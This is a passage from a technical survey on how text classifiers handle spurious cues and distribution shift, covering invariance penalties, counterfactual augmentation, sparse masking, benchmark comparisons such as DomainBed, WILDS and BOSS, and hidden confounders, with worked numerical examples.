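| Method | TOEFL17, known prompts | TOEFL17, new prompt | Reddit, European forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Gradient reversal, as in DANN | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
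| Alternating training with several adversaries | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

On the essays, the method gained 2.1 points on new prompts and lost almost nothing on known ones. On Reddit, it did worse than the plain classifier in both columns. It did rely less on topic words, since masking them in posts from the European forums lowered its score by 10.1 points, compared with 19.7 for the plain classifier. But the method had weakened a cue that was still useful outside those forums, where masking the same words lowered the plain classifier's score from 25.7% to 21.0%. A Swede may well mention Sweden in a forum about cooking, for example.

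Gradient reversal performed close to chance on TOEFL17. Kumar and colleagues found it unstable and very sensitive to its settings. They note that it has worked with categorical attributes such as domain or binary gender, so its failure with a continuous topic distribution may not carry over to ordinary DANN.

### Independent of the cue overall, or given the label?

Kumar and colleagues pushed the topic out of the representation altogether. Whether that is the right target depends on what causes what, according to Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They write Z for the cue and X(z) for the text as it would have been if the cue had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

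f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each text, so nobody can check this directly. But Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor must meet a condition that ordinary data can test:

- If the label causes the text, predictions are independent of the cue among texts with the same label.
- If the text causes the label and a confounder links the cue to the label, predictions are independent of the cue overall.
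- If the text causes the label and the link comes only from how the sample was selected, predictions are again independent of the cue given the label. This case also requires that the cue-related parts of the text say nothing more about the label once the cue and the unaffected parts are known.

A film review written to explain a star rating is an example of the first case, with the film's genre as the cue. The number of "helpful" votes on a product review fits the second, because readers vote after reading the text. The cue could be the review's sentiment, which might correlate with votes because book buyers write more positive reviews and vote "helpful" more often.

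Veitch and colleagues enforce the condition by adding an MMD penalty to the cross-entropy loss. The marginal penalty compares predictions for texts with Z = 0 and texts with Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each label and adds up the results. Both penalties need the cue's value for every training text but only one training domain.

The marginal penalty is the wrong one when the label causes the text, as in the running example. Suppose a classifier uses only the words. In the pooled training data, 85% of reviews tagged "Amazon" are positive, so 71% of them have positive words, compared with 29% of reviews tagged "Yelp". The classifier's predictions correlate with the tag even though it never uses the tag, so the marginal penalty is above zero. A classifier that gives one fixed score to each combination of words and tag can meet the marginal condition exactly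 only by scoring reviews on whether the two features agree, or by giving every review the same score. Neither kind of score gives any information about the label. The conditional penalty is zero for the words-only classifier.

The opposite mistake is possible when the text causes the label. Suppose half of all reviews are thorough, half are positive, and the two are independent. Readers find a review helpful with these probabilities:

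| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 90% | 60% |
| Brief | 40% | 10% |

The predictions of a classifier that relies only on thoroughness are independent of sentiment overall. But among helpful reviews, 69% of the positive ones and 86% of the negative ones are thorough, because a negative review needs more in its favour to win votes. The conditional penalty would therefore penalise the right classifier.

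Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment, they added a suffix to common words such as "the" to mark the cue, and made the cue agree with the review's score only 30% of the time. They then swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed. At best, it changed 1.4% of the time with the conditional penalty, which matches the causal direction here, and 2.8% with the marginal one. The marginal penalty could also make predictions stable, but it greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

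In a more natural test, the cue was the review's sentiment, and the label was either the product's category, which influences the text, or the review's helpfulness. Swapping positive and negative adjectives changed predictions less when the penalty matched the causal direction. For the category label, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swap than it was without a penalty. The matching penalty also made accuracy more stable under shift, though it somewhat lowered accuracy on the training distribution. Without a penalty, the helpfulness classifier did worse than chance when the agreement between sentiment and label rose from 30% in training to 80% in testing. On MNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, only the conditional penalty improved worst-group accuracy.

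These penalties do not guarantee counterfactual invariance, since a predictor can meet the condition without being invariant. The theorem that links invariance to performance in new domains also assumes that the share of each label stays fixed. If the text causes the label and a confounder is present, the theorem also requires the effects of the text and the confounder to be additive. If they interact, the stable part of the text can have a different relation to the label in each domain.

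Invariance can also discard useful information. Enthusiastic reviewers might write longer and therefore more helpful reviews in every domain, but a classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm cannot use the extra detail it produced.

When domains differ only in how an unobserved confounder is distributed and the label causes the text, the stable part of the text is independent of the domain given the label, which is the condition behind class-conditional alignment. Veitch and colleagues call this match essentially a coincidence, so their theory should not be read as a theory of DANN with the domain in place of Z. A review's score and its source website are different variables, and they see no reason why the quality of a review should be invariant to its website.

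### When nobody has observed the cue

Labelling the cue for every text is often impossible. In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, Jiang and Veitch present ACTIR, a method that doesn't need cue labels but does need several training domains. It applies to cases where the label causes the input. They assume that an unobserved variable U influences both the label and an unobserved cue Z, and that only the distribution of U changes between domains.

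ACTIR learns two functions of the input. One, g(X), should capture the stable part and the other, h(X), the part that Z affects. The score in domain e is

fᵉ(X) = g(X) + Mᵉ · h(X)

where Mᵉ is a set of weights specific to that domain. Jiang and Veitch prove that if g and h capture the right parts, they are independent given the label. Training penalises a simplified measure of dependence between them while fitting Mᵉ in each domain. For a new domain, the method uses g alone.

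In the running example, g should capture the words and h the tag. Independence given the label would also hold with the roles reversed, but the reversal is ruled out because the tag's ideal weight differs between A and B, and only the weights on h may vary. The general method does not guarantee that wrong solutions are ruled out, and Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that several pairs of functions may fit.

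Their tests used synthetic data and images. On a version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 28.2%, IRM 60.0% and ACTIR 70.3%. ACTIR reached 85.3% with ten labelled examples from the test domain, but that counts as adaptation. The team chose settings on a validation domain in which colour agreed with the label 20% of the time, close to the test domain's 10%. On tissue images from a new hospital, ACTIR scored 77.7% and ERM 70.8%. These tests do not show how well ACTIR could separate sentiment from an unnamed cue in the representation of a fine-tuned text encoder.

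### Rewriting texts with the cue changed

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training texts in which the cue is changed but the label stays the same, unlike in counterfactual editing, where the label changes too. Adding a copy of every review from A and B with the platform tag switched would make the tag agree with the label exactly half the time, so ERM would give it no weight and score 80% at deployment. Even if the rewriting switched the tag in only 15% of the copies, the tag would agree with the label in just under 80% of the enlarged training set, so ERM would give slightly more weight to the words.

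In the causal graph used by Ilse and colleagues, a hidden confounder influences both the domain and the label, the domain produces some features of the input, and the label produces others. They count an edit as simulating an intervention if it gives the same result as changing the domain's features before the input was formed, with the label's features untouched. An edit that changes only some of the domain's features or damages the label's features fails this test, though it may still help if it weakens the domain's features more than the label's. To choose among edits, they propose training a classifier to recognise the domain and keeping the edits that make this hardest. Their own edits were image transformations such as rotation and changes of hue, which are much easier to control than a rewritten paragraph.

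Feder, Wald and colleagues, in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, apply the idea to clinical notes. A hospital may send patients with a certain condition to particular caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style becomes a cue to the diagnosis. Ideally, every caregiver would write a note about every patient. As a substitute, a language model could rewrite each note in another caregiver's style. But if that caregiver mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the model may treat blood pressure readings as part of the style and invent them for a patient who has none. Similarly, a model that imitates mostly negative Yelp reviews might add complaints to a positive review, which would then keep its positive label. If the sentiment reversed in every copy along with the tag, the enlarged training set would contain no information about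 the label.

Their method, CATO, uses additional data about each case, such as medications and laboratory results, to separate style from substance. It comes in two versions:

- For restaurant reviews, it finds reviews with similar ratings but a different value of the cue, and prompts a language model to rewrite the text in their style.
- For clinical notes, it edits vectors instead of words. It takes the vector of a patient's earlier note, finds a similar patient whose later note came from another caregiver, and adds the change between that second patient's two notes.

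In the restaurant data, the cue was whether a review mentioned the food. Feder and colleagues selected reviews so that the cue correlated with the rating at 0.72, then tested a logistic regression classifier on data where this correlation had changed.

| Training data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 85% | 64% |
| Original reviews, reweighted | 84% | 68% |
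| With unguided rewrites | 80% | 62% |
| With CATO's rewrites | 84% | 75% |

Unguided rewriting was worse than no rewriting. CATO raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 when identifying medical conditions in clinical notes from hospitals outside the training data. It also did better than reweighting, an MMD penalty, IRM and group DRO.

With unlimited data, reweighting would reach the same solution as rewriting. But when the cue and the label are strongly correlated, few examples contradict the cue, and putting large weights on them makes the result noisy. Rewriting creates more examples that contradict the cue. Feder and colleagues simulated incomplete edits and found that they reduced accuracy most when the correlation was strong, but reweighting did better only when the edits were very poor.

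CATO's central assumption is that the additional data account for everything that influences both the cue and the text. For clinical notes, this means that among patients matched on medications and test results, which caregiver a patient saw must be unrelated to what any caregiver would have written. An unrecorded difference that affects both, such as how ill the patient looked, would violate this assumption. Each caregiver must also have seen some patients of each kind, or there are no comparable patients to match. Finally, someone has to know what the cue is. General augmentation does not require this knowledge, but there is no particular reason to expect it to break the link between a cue and the label, because a paraphrase of a review tagged "Amazon" usually keeps the tag.

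### IMO's sparse masks

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) also found in *IMO* that general augmentation did poorly. They trained classifiers on one of four sentiment datasets (Amazon, Yelp, IMDB and tweets) and tested them on the other three. BERT's average accuracy was slightly lower with synonym replacement, translation into another language and back, or paraphrasing than with plain fine-tuning.

Their own method, IMO, works with a single training domain and no labels for the cue. It multiplies each feature of the token vectors by a learned weight, which is set to zero if its absolute value is below a learned threshold. A penalty during training favours high thresholds, which remove more features. IMO trains this mask for the top layer of the encoder, freezes it, and then moves down one layer at a time. An attention module uses the remaining features to identify the most important words. Accuracy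 on held-out data from the training domain determines how many layers get masks.

With BART, a pretrained model related to BERT, IMO averaged 91.8% over the twelve pairs of training and test datasets, while plain BART scored 85.8%. The strongest baseline was an early ChatGPT model (gpt-3.5-turbo), which scored 88.7% when given a few examples in its prompt. IMO's lead over it is 3.15 points in the paper's results table but 2.63 in its text. Training order mattered a great deal, since training the masks from the bottom up gave 73.3% and training them all at once gave 71.9%.

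Both the masks and the attention module contributed to the gain. Accuracy was 85.9% with neither component, 88.5% with the masks alone and 89.0% with the attention module alone. IMO helped most when training data were scarce. With 1,000 Amazon reviews, it averaged 88.2% on the other three datasets, compared with 68.4% without the masks and attention. Some of its advantage may therefore come from learning sentiment more efficiently, regardless of how it handles spurious cues.

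Feng and colleagues argue that a sparsity penalty removes non-causal features because these add nothing once the causal features are known. The running example violates this premise, as the tag lowers the training loss even when the words are available. A penalty strong enough to leave only one feature would keep the tag, because the tag alone gives the lower loss. Feng and colleagues also assume that the label does not cause any feature of the text, since people assign labels after reading. Veitch and colleagues make the opposite assumption for Amazon review scores, which come from the reviewers themselves.

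### Misleading domain labels

In *Learning Beyond Domains*, Li, Wang and colleagues pursue the same aim as DANN but try to avoid the heavy computation and instability of adversarial training. Their method, GenPromptCL, adds two short prompts to each text, and the model fills in the label in one and the domain in the other. During training, the target for the domain blank is always a randomly chosen wrong domain. A further loss term pulls together texts in a batch that have the same label and pushes apart those with different labels.

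It is not obvious why the wrong targets would make the representation domain-invariant, as Li and colleagues expect. With three training domains, a model that recognises the true domain can rule it out and split its probability between the other two, for an average loss of ln 2 = 0.69. A model with no information about the domain can only spread its probability over all three, for a loss of ln 3 = 1.10. The loss therefore rewards recognising the domain. The uniform target in Kumar and colleagues' method does not have this problem.

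The tests used RoBERTa and held out one domain at a time. The table shows macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each label and then averages those scores.

| Task | GenPromptCL | Best baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Amazon, four product types) | 92.04 | 91.85 | 0.19 |
| Rumour detection (PHEME, five news events) | 78.18 | 75.47 | 2.71 |
| Inference (MNLI, five genres) | 81.74 | 80.89 | 0.85 |

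The gain on Amazon is about the size of the variation between the three runs. The alignment baselines varied much more from task to task. A deep version of CORAL scored 80.8 on Amazon, 72.3 on PHEME and only 18.8 on MNLI, while the adversarial method PDA scored 91.7, 40.8 and 27.0. IRM also scored low, but it ran on a smaller network than the other methods, so its scores are weak evidence about the method itself.

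An ablation on Amazon casts further doubt on the value of the misleading labels. The average was 91.5 with neither component, with only the misleading labels, and with only the grouping of texts by label. It rose to 92.0 only when Li and colleagues combined the two.

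## How the methods compare in published benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared GenPromptCL with nine other methods. On the Amazon reviews, seven of the nine came within 1.2 points of GenPromptCL. The sentiment and rumour results do not include plain fine-tuning, so they do not show whether any of the ten methods improves on it.

### What a fair comparison requires

In most domain generalisation benchmarks, researchers hold out each domain in turn, train on the others, test on the held-out domain and average the scores. The average can conceal failure in one domain. If we treat the running example's three domains as such a benchmark, ERM scores 10% when the deployment domain is held out. When A or B is held out, the training data include the deployment domain, so the tag agrees with the label only about half the time overall, and ERM relies on the words and scores 80%. The average is 57%,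 which suggests a mediocre classifier rather than one that fails completely in the deployment domain.

A fair comparison also requires the same tuning effort for every method, since the best of a hundred settings will usually beat the best of five. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each method 20 randomly drawn settings per test domain. Many papers repeat the winning setting with a few random seeds, but this doesn't measure the effect of luck in the search itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

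The last requirement is a rule for choosing among the settings. They compared three:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain resembles them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** hides each training domain in turn and picks the setting that does best on the hidden ones. It assumes that the training and test domains come from a common distribution of domains.
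- **Oracle selection** picks the model that does best on data from the test domain, which a real user would not have.

The table applies these rules to a choice between the ERM solution and the words-only classifier in the running example.

| Rule | Score of ERM | Score of words only | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85% | 80% | ERM |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 82.5% | 80% | ERM |
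| Oracle selection | 10% | 80% | Words only |

Both of the permissible rules select the classifier that fails. With only two training domains, cross-validation also cannot distinguish a weak IRM penalty from a strong one, because each round trains on a single domain, where the ERM solution already satisfies IRM's condition.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. They accept oracle results as an intermediate step in research if researchers label them as such and limit access to the test data. In their own oracle runs, they evaluated each choice of settings on the test domain only once and did not use early stopping.

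### DomainBed

DomainBed, the software they built for this study, originally contained nine methods and seven image datasets. The table gives average accuracy across the seven datasets for the families in this report, with each domain serving as a group for group DRO. The last two columns show Colored MNIST alone.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Cross-validation | Oracle | Colored MNIST, training-domain validation | Colored MNIST, oracle |
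|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |

No method's average was more than one point above ERM's under any selection rule. On Colored MNIST, the dataset most like the running example, IRM was no better than ERM with training-domain validation, but almost 12 points better with oracle selection. Comparing an oracle-tuned IRM with an ERM tuned without test data would misleadingly show an 18-point gain. IRM's small lead in the oracle average also depends on this dataset. Without it, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

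ERM did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave it strong image augmentation, careful tuning and a larger network than most earlier studies had used. On PACS, a mix of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with a previous best of 84.5% for a specialised method. They note that this result does not refute the earlier work, since other methods might also improve with the same changes. Still, it means that a gain over a poorly tuned baseline is weak evidence for a new method.

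The benchmark may give IRM little chance to show an advantage, because IRM was designed for cases where the relation between an input and its label changes across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label.

### Amazon and CivilComments in WILDS

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compared the same families on shifts that arise in practice. Two of their ten datasets involve ordinary text classification, and they used DistilBERT for both.

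The Amazon task is to predict a review's rating from one to five stars, and each reviewer is a domain. No test reviewer appears in the training data. The metric is the 10th percentile of per-reviewer accuracy.

In CivilComments, the test comments come from new articles but mention the same eight demographic identities as the training comments, such as "female", "Muslim" or "Black". For each identity, Koh and colleagues measure the model's accuracy on toxic comments and on non-toxic comments. The score is the lowest of these 16 accuracies. They class this task as subpopulation shift rather than domain generalisation.

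| Dataset | Average accuracy, ERM | Metric | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 71.9% | 10th percentile | 53.8% | 52.4% | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| CivilComments | 92.2% | Worst group | 56.0% | 66.3% | 70.0% | 65.6% |

IRM, CORAL and Group DRO all improved on ERM on CivilComments, but none did on Amazon. Koh and colleagues attribute the CivilComments gains of IRM and CORAL to their implementation, which draws examples from the minority domain more often. These two gains are therefore better evidence for balancing the groups than for IRM's invariance or CORAL's alignment. Group DRO's 14-point gain on CivilComments fits its purpose, since it balances the same groups in training that appear in the test set.

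They chose all settings on a separate validation set with its own distribution shift, which for Amazon means a third set of reviewers. This avoids using test data, as oracle selection does, and avoids assuming that the test domain looks like the training domains. But it requires spare labelled domains, which a company with reviews from two platforms would not have.

The 18-point gap between average and 10th-percentile accuracy on Amazon overstates how much reviewers differ. If every reviewer had written 75 reviews, all equally easy to classify, chance alone would put the 10th percentile about 7 points below the average.

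### How the metric changes the ranking

Average accuracy weights each group by its size. If the worst-performing group makes up 1% of the test set, raising its accuracy from 56% to 70% adds only 0.14 points to the average. A method that does this but loses half a point on the rest of the test set will look worse by average accuracy and much better by worst-group accuracy.

The running example shows the same conflict. On held-out reviews from A and B, ERM has higher average accuracy than group DRO (85% against 80%) but lower worst-group accuracy (0% against 80%). At deployment, group DRO is better on both measures. Worst-group accuracy ranked the methods correctly before deployment because it does not depend on how common each group is.

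Worst-group accuracy varies more between runs than average accuracy does. Over repeated runs of ERM on CivilComments, the standard deviation was 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy and 0.1 for average accuracy. If each method is run only once, a lead of three or four points in worst-group accuracy may be due to chance.

### BOSS: choosing harder shifts

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that many text benchmarks are too easy because researchers choose popular datasets without checking how much they differ. IMDb and SST, a common pair in sentiment research, both contain film reviews. Yuan, Chen and colleagues built their own benchmark, BOSS, which covers five tasks, three of them classification. For each task, they chose a large, varied training dataset and looked for test datasets from different sources with dissimilar content,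 giving priority to those on which a trained model lost the most accuracy.

T5-large, a pretrained text-to-text model, was trained to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral. It scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews, 92.7% on IMDb, which is easier because it has no neutral reviews, and 89.3% on Yelp. Accuracy was much lower on three other datasets: 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on tweets from SemEval and 47.4% on DynaSent, part of which people wrote to fool a model. These three became the sentiment test sets in BOSS.

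The other classification tasks use CivilComments and MNLI for training and test on datasets such as covertly hateful tweets and legal contracts. The table gives mean accuracy over the three shifted test sets for each task. FreeLB is an adversarial training method that adds small disturbances to the word vectors, focal loss puts more weight on hard examples, and label smoothing discourages extreme confidence.

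| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning (ERM) | 57.5% | 63.4% | 45.5% |
| FreeLB | 57.5% | 64.6% | 46.9% |
| Focal loss | 57.7% | 62.6% | 46.4% |
| Label smoothing | 56.6% | 62.8% | 46.2% |
| Model ensemble | 53.4% | 57.8% | 23.6% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude from their BOSS benchmark that standard fine-tuning remains a strong baseline, as it was in DomainBed. They did not test IRM, group DRO or alignment methods, so BOSS does not rank them.

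The small differences may also be unreliable. The paper names T5-base as the model for this comparison, but its ERM sentiment scores are identical to those for T5-large. If the baseline was the larger model, the comparison is unfair to the other methods. For toxicity, two tables in the paper give different scores for what should be the same baseline. On one test set, the scores differ by almost 7 points, which is more than most of the gaps between methods.

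For BOSS, Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, training time, the amount of data and the number of trainable parameters, and compared accuracy on the training dataset with accuracy on other datasets. For sentiment, the two rose together, so choosing settings by training-domain validation would usually work well. It would work badly for adversarially altered toxic comments, where accuracy fell as accuracy on ordinary CivilComments rose. They suggest that the better-fitting models relied more on spurious correlations, which the alterations removed.

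### Why a natural shift may not test for a cue

In the running example, ERM's accuracy at deployment equals the share of reviews in which the tag agrees with the label. If that share fell to 75%, ERM would score only 5 points below the words-only classifier, and at 83% it would score higher. A test set reveals reliance on a cue only if the cue is much less reliable there than in training, and does so most clearly if the link between cue and label has reversed.

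Many natural shifts cause no appreciable loss of accuracy. Koh and colleagues left several shifts out of WILDS for this reason, including Amazon reviews across product categories and over time, and Yelp reviews across users and over time. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) evaluated 19 fine-tuned models on a wide range of shifted classification datasets and found 14 pairs of training and test sets that no longer showed a robustness failure. Sentiment classification and inference had less room for improvement than the other tasks. All the pairs with accuracy below 44% used challenge sets, which target particular weaknesses and may not resemble an ordinary change of genre or platform.

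A large drop also does not prove that a model used a spurious cue, because the test texts may be harder. Koh and colleagues recommend comparing two models on the same test data, one trained on the original domains and one whose training data include the test domain. If the second model also does badly, the shift is not the main cause. BOSS does not make this comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the drop on DynaSent comes from the shift and how much from sentences that would be difficult for any model.

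To detect a cue, researchers need to control it, using group labels, edited texts or a dataset in which the cue's association with the label changes by a known amount. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) is a step towards this, providing software for testing text classifiers when the association between a text's source and its label changes.

### Large language models on shifted text

Yuan and colleagues also tested language models by prompting them with instructions instead of training them on the task. The table compares fine-tuned T5 with gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, prompted without examples.

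| Test set | Fine-tuned T5 | Prompted gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (T5's training source) | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| DynaSent | 47.4% | 74.5% |
| SemEval | 49.9% | 68.3% |
| SST | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| MNLI (T5's training source) | 89.4% | 68.8% |
| ANLI | 36.2% | 46.8% |
| ContractNLI | 37.1% | 50.8% |
| WANLI | 63.3% | 49.0% |

The fine-tuned model did better than the prompted model on its training source and worse on every other test set except WANLI. This would be expected if T5 had learned cues specific to Amazon reviews during fine-tuning, since the prompted model was not trained on the Amazon set for this task and could not pick up cues from it. But Yuan and colleagues warn that the test sets may have been in the language models' pretraining data. The choice of test sets also favours the prompted model, since they were included partly because T5 performed poorly on them. Size alone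 made little difference. T5-3B, with three billion parameters and full fine-tuning on Amazon, averaged 58.7% on the three shifted sentiment sets, about a point above the smaller model.

Yang and colleagues report that on GLUE-X, another collection of text tasks with distribution shift, humans reached 80.1% accuracy and the best model 74.6%. InstructGPT and ChatGPT also scored below humans. All these models are now several generations old.

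Newer evaluations tend to study different problems. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) evaluates classifiers that distinguish human from machine writing. When the researchers held out one benchmark at a time, classifiers fine-tuned on several others beat models without fine-tuning, but their accuracy remained far below the in-distribution level. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on labels from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The larger model scored 68.6% on out-of-distribution text classification, barely above the small model's 68.2%. The paper's best method, which combines labels from three small models, reached 71.1%, but the comparison does not include the families of methods discussed here. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies changes in what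 users ask a deployed model. According to the paper, "out of distribution" is harder to define for language than for other kinds of data, partly because nobody has a good model of how natural language is distributed.

### A link between syntax and subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) study whether models associate subject areas such as geography, which they call "domains", with sentence patterns. This is the closest large-model counterpart to an injected-cue experiment. In their opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech.

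The researchers built 21,606 training examples from Wikipedia facts to control the association between grammatical pattern and subject. Each type of fact, such as the country a place belongs to, had its own grammatical pattern, with wording that did not otherwise reveal the subject. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, and tested whether the models could complete the facts when a sentence used its usual pattern and when it used one from another subject. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned versions.

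| Model size | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Changing the grammatical pattern roughly halved accuracy even though the facts were the same, while changing the meaning had little effect. The largest model was no more robust than the smallest. The models must also have used some of the wording, because accuracy was only 13% to 24% when the researchers filled the pattern with random words of the right parts of speech.

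They then used Sentiment140, a dataset of tweets, and E-SNLI, an inference dataset, to look for the same effect in existing models. For each example, they tried a range of prompt templates and counted those that gave a correct answer as "in-domain" and the rest as "cross-domain". They replaced words in both sets with synonyms and measured accuracy again. On the tweets, in-domain and cross-domain accuracy was 85% and 48% for OLMo-2-7B, 100% and 44% for GPT-4o-mini, and 69% and 36% for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

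This part of the evidence is much weaker. The cross-domain prompts are by definition the ones a model has already failed on, and a model that fails on a prompt will often fail on a close rewording, whatever the reason. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the datasets. They did not test reasoning models.

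### Which findings researchers have retested

In a synthetic experiment, Shaib and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make models with 13 billion parameters, like small encoders, depend on a superficial pattern that happens to be reliable in the training data. Yuan and colleagues retested the loss of accuracy on new sources and found that it persisted with T5-3B and was smaller for sentiment with prompted models.

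No comparable study has tested the rankings of the method families. The scores for IRM, group DRO and CORAL in WILDS come from DistilBERT, and those in DomainBed come from image networks. Yuan and colleagues use larger models to compare ways of prompting and fine-tuning, and Shaib and colleagues do not train with any of the specialised methods. It is unknown whether group DRO would still beat ERM by 14 points on CivilComments with a current language model.

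Reweighting would not help on Shaib and colleagues' synthetic data. The patterns and subjects are known, so group labels are available, but each type of fact appears with only one pattern in training. The groups that contradict the association between pattern and subject therefore have no examples to reweight. The training data would need more sentences that express the same facts in other patterns, which is close to Shaib and colleagues' recommendation to vary syntax within each subject.

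## How a hidden confounder makes these methods fail

In the running example, the sentiment words predict the correct label in 80% of reviews in every domain, so a method succeeds if it relies on them and ignores the tag. With a latent confounder, there may be no feature that is equally reliable in every domain. The same sentence can then point to different labels on different platforms, depending on who tends to write it there. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide distribution shifts into observable and unobservable parts and argue that established methods address only the observable part.

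### Why the learned prediction changes

Let u be the hidden variable and σ the regime, meaning the conditions that produced the data, such as training or deployment. By the law of total probability,

p(y | x; σ) = Σᵤ p(y | u, x) · p(u | x; σ)

If u is the type of person writing, the first factor is the label distribution for a text x by a writer of type u, and the second is the probability that a text x comes from such a writer. *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Causal Representation Learning* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the causal approach, assumes that a change of regime affects only how texts are generated. The first factor then stays the same, but the second changes because, by Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(x | u; σ) · p(u). A classifier trained with ERM learns the whole sum for the training regime and cannot separate the two factors,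 because its data do not include u.

Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, write the prediction as the same kind of average and conclude that two standard assumptions about distribution shift no longer fit. Reddy and colleagues set out the causal structures in which each assumption would hold:

| What the hidden variable influences | What stays the same when its distribution shifts | Usual name |
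|---|---|---|
| Only the label, which then causes the text | The distribution of texts given the label | Label shift |
| Only the text, which then causes the label | The distribution of labels given the text | Covariate shift |
| Both | The joint distribution of text and label given the hidden variable | Confounding shift |

The stable quantity in the last row is of no direct use, because nobody has observed the variable it depends on.

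The interventional prediction avoids the shifting factor by replacing it with the overall share of each type of writer:

p(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ p(y | u, x) · p(u)

Neither factor now depends on how texts come about, so the prediction is the same in every regime that has the same p(u).

### Two kinds of shopper

Take the review "Does the job". Suppose half of all shoppers are easy-going and half are demanding, and nobody has recorded which is which. The review is positive 90% of the time when an easy-going shopper writes it and 30% of the time when a demanding one does. On the training platforms, easy-going shoppers are nine times as likely as demanding ones to write it, so they account for 90% of its uses. On the new platform, demanding shoppers are nine times as likely to write it, so easy-going shoppers account for 10%.

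- In training, the share of positive reviews is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%.
- At deployment, it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%.
- The interventional prediction uses the overall shares, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%.

The table gives the average log loss of each prediction for this one text.

| Predicted probability of a positive label | Loss in training | Loss at deployment |
|---|---|---|
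| 84% (correct in training) | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| 60% (interventional) | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 36% (correct at deployment) | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The interventional prediction raises the loss by 0.14 in training and lowers it by 0.47 at deployment. Its deployment loss is close to the best achievable, but a guess of 50% would do better, with a loss of 0.69. At least for this text, the interventional prediction improves confidence but not accuracy. Since 84% and 60% are both above one half, both predictions label the review positive, which is right only 36% of the time on the new platform.

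The interventional prediction has a lower loss than the training predictor only if the shift is large enough that easy-going shoppers write less than about 72% of these reviews at deployment.

### Why the data do not determine the interventional prediction

Computing the 60% required knowing how each type of shopper behaves. Yu and colleagues cite the standard result that, without further assumptions, data on texts and labels alone do not identify p(y | do(x)). Two small models show why. In both, x and y are each 0 or 1, the two values of x are equally common, and y equals x in 90% of cases.

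- In the first model, x is a fair coin flip that causes y, and y copies x with a 10% error rate.
- In the second model, a hidden u is a fair coin flip. The value of x is always equal to u, and y copies u with a 10% error rate. Here x has no effect on y.

Both models give the same joint distribution of x and y, so no amount of data on x and y can tell the models apart. But if someone sets x to 1 from outside, y is 1 with probability 90% in the first model and 50% in the second. If x takes the opposite value to u at deployment in the second model, y equals x in only 10% of cases, and a classifier that predicts y = x fails. In the first model, no change in how x arises can affect that classifier's accuracy.

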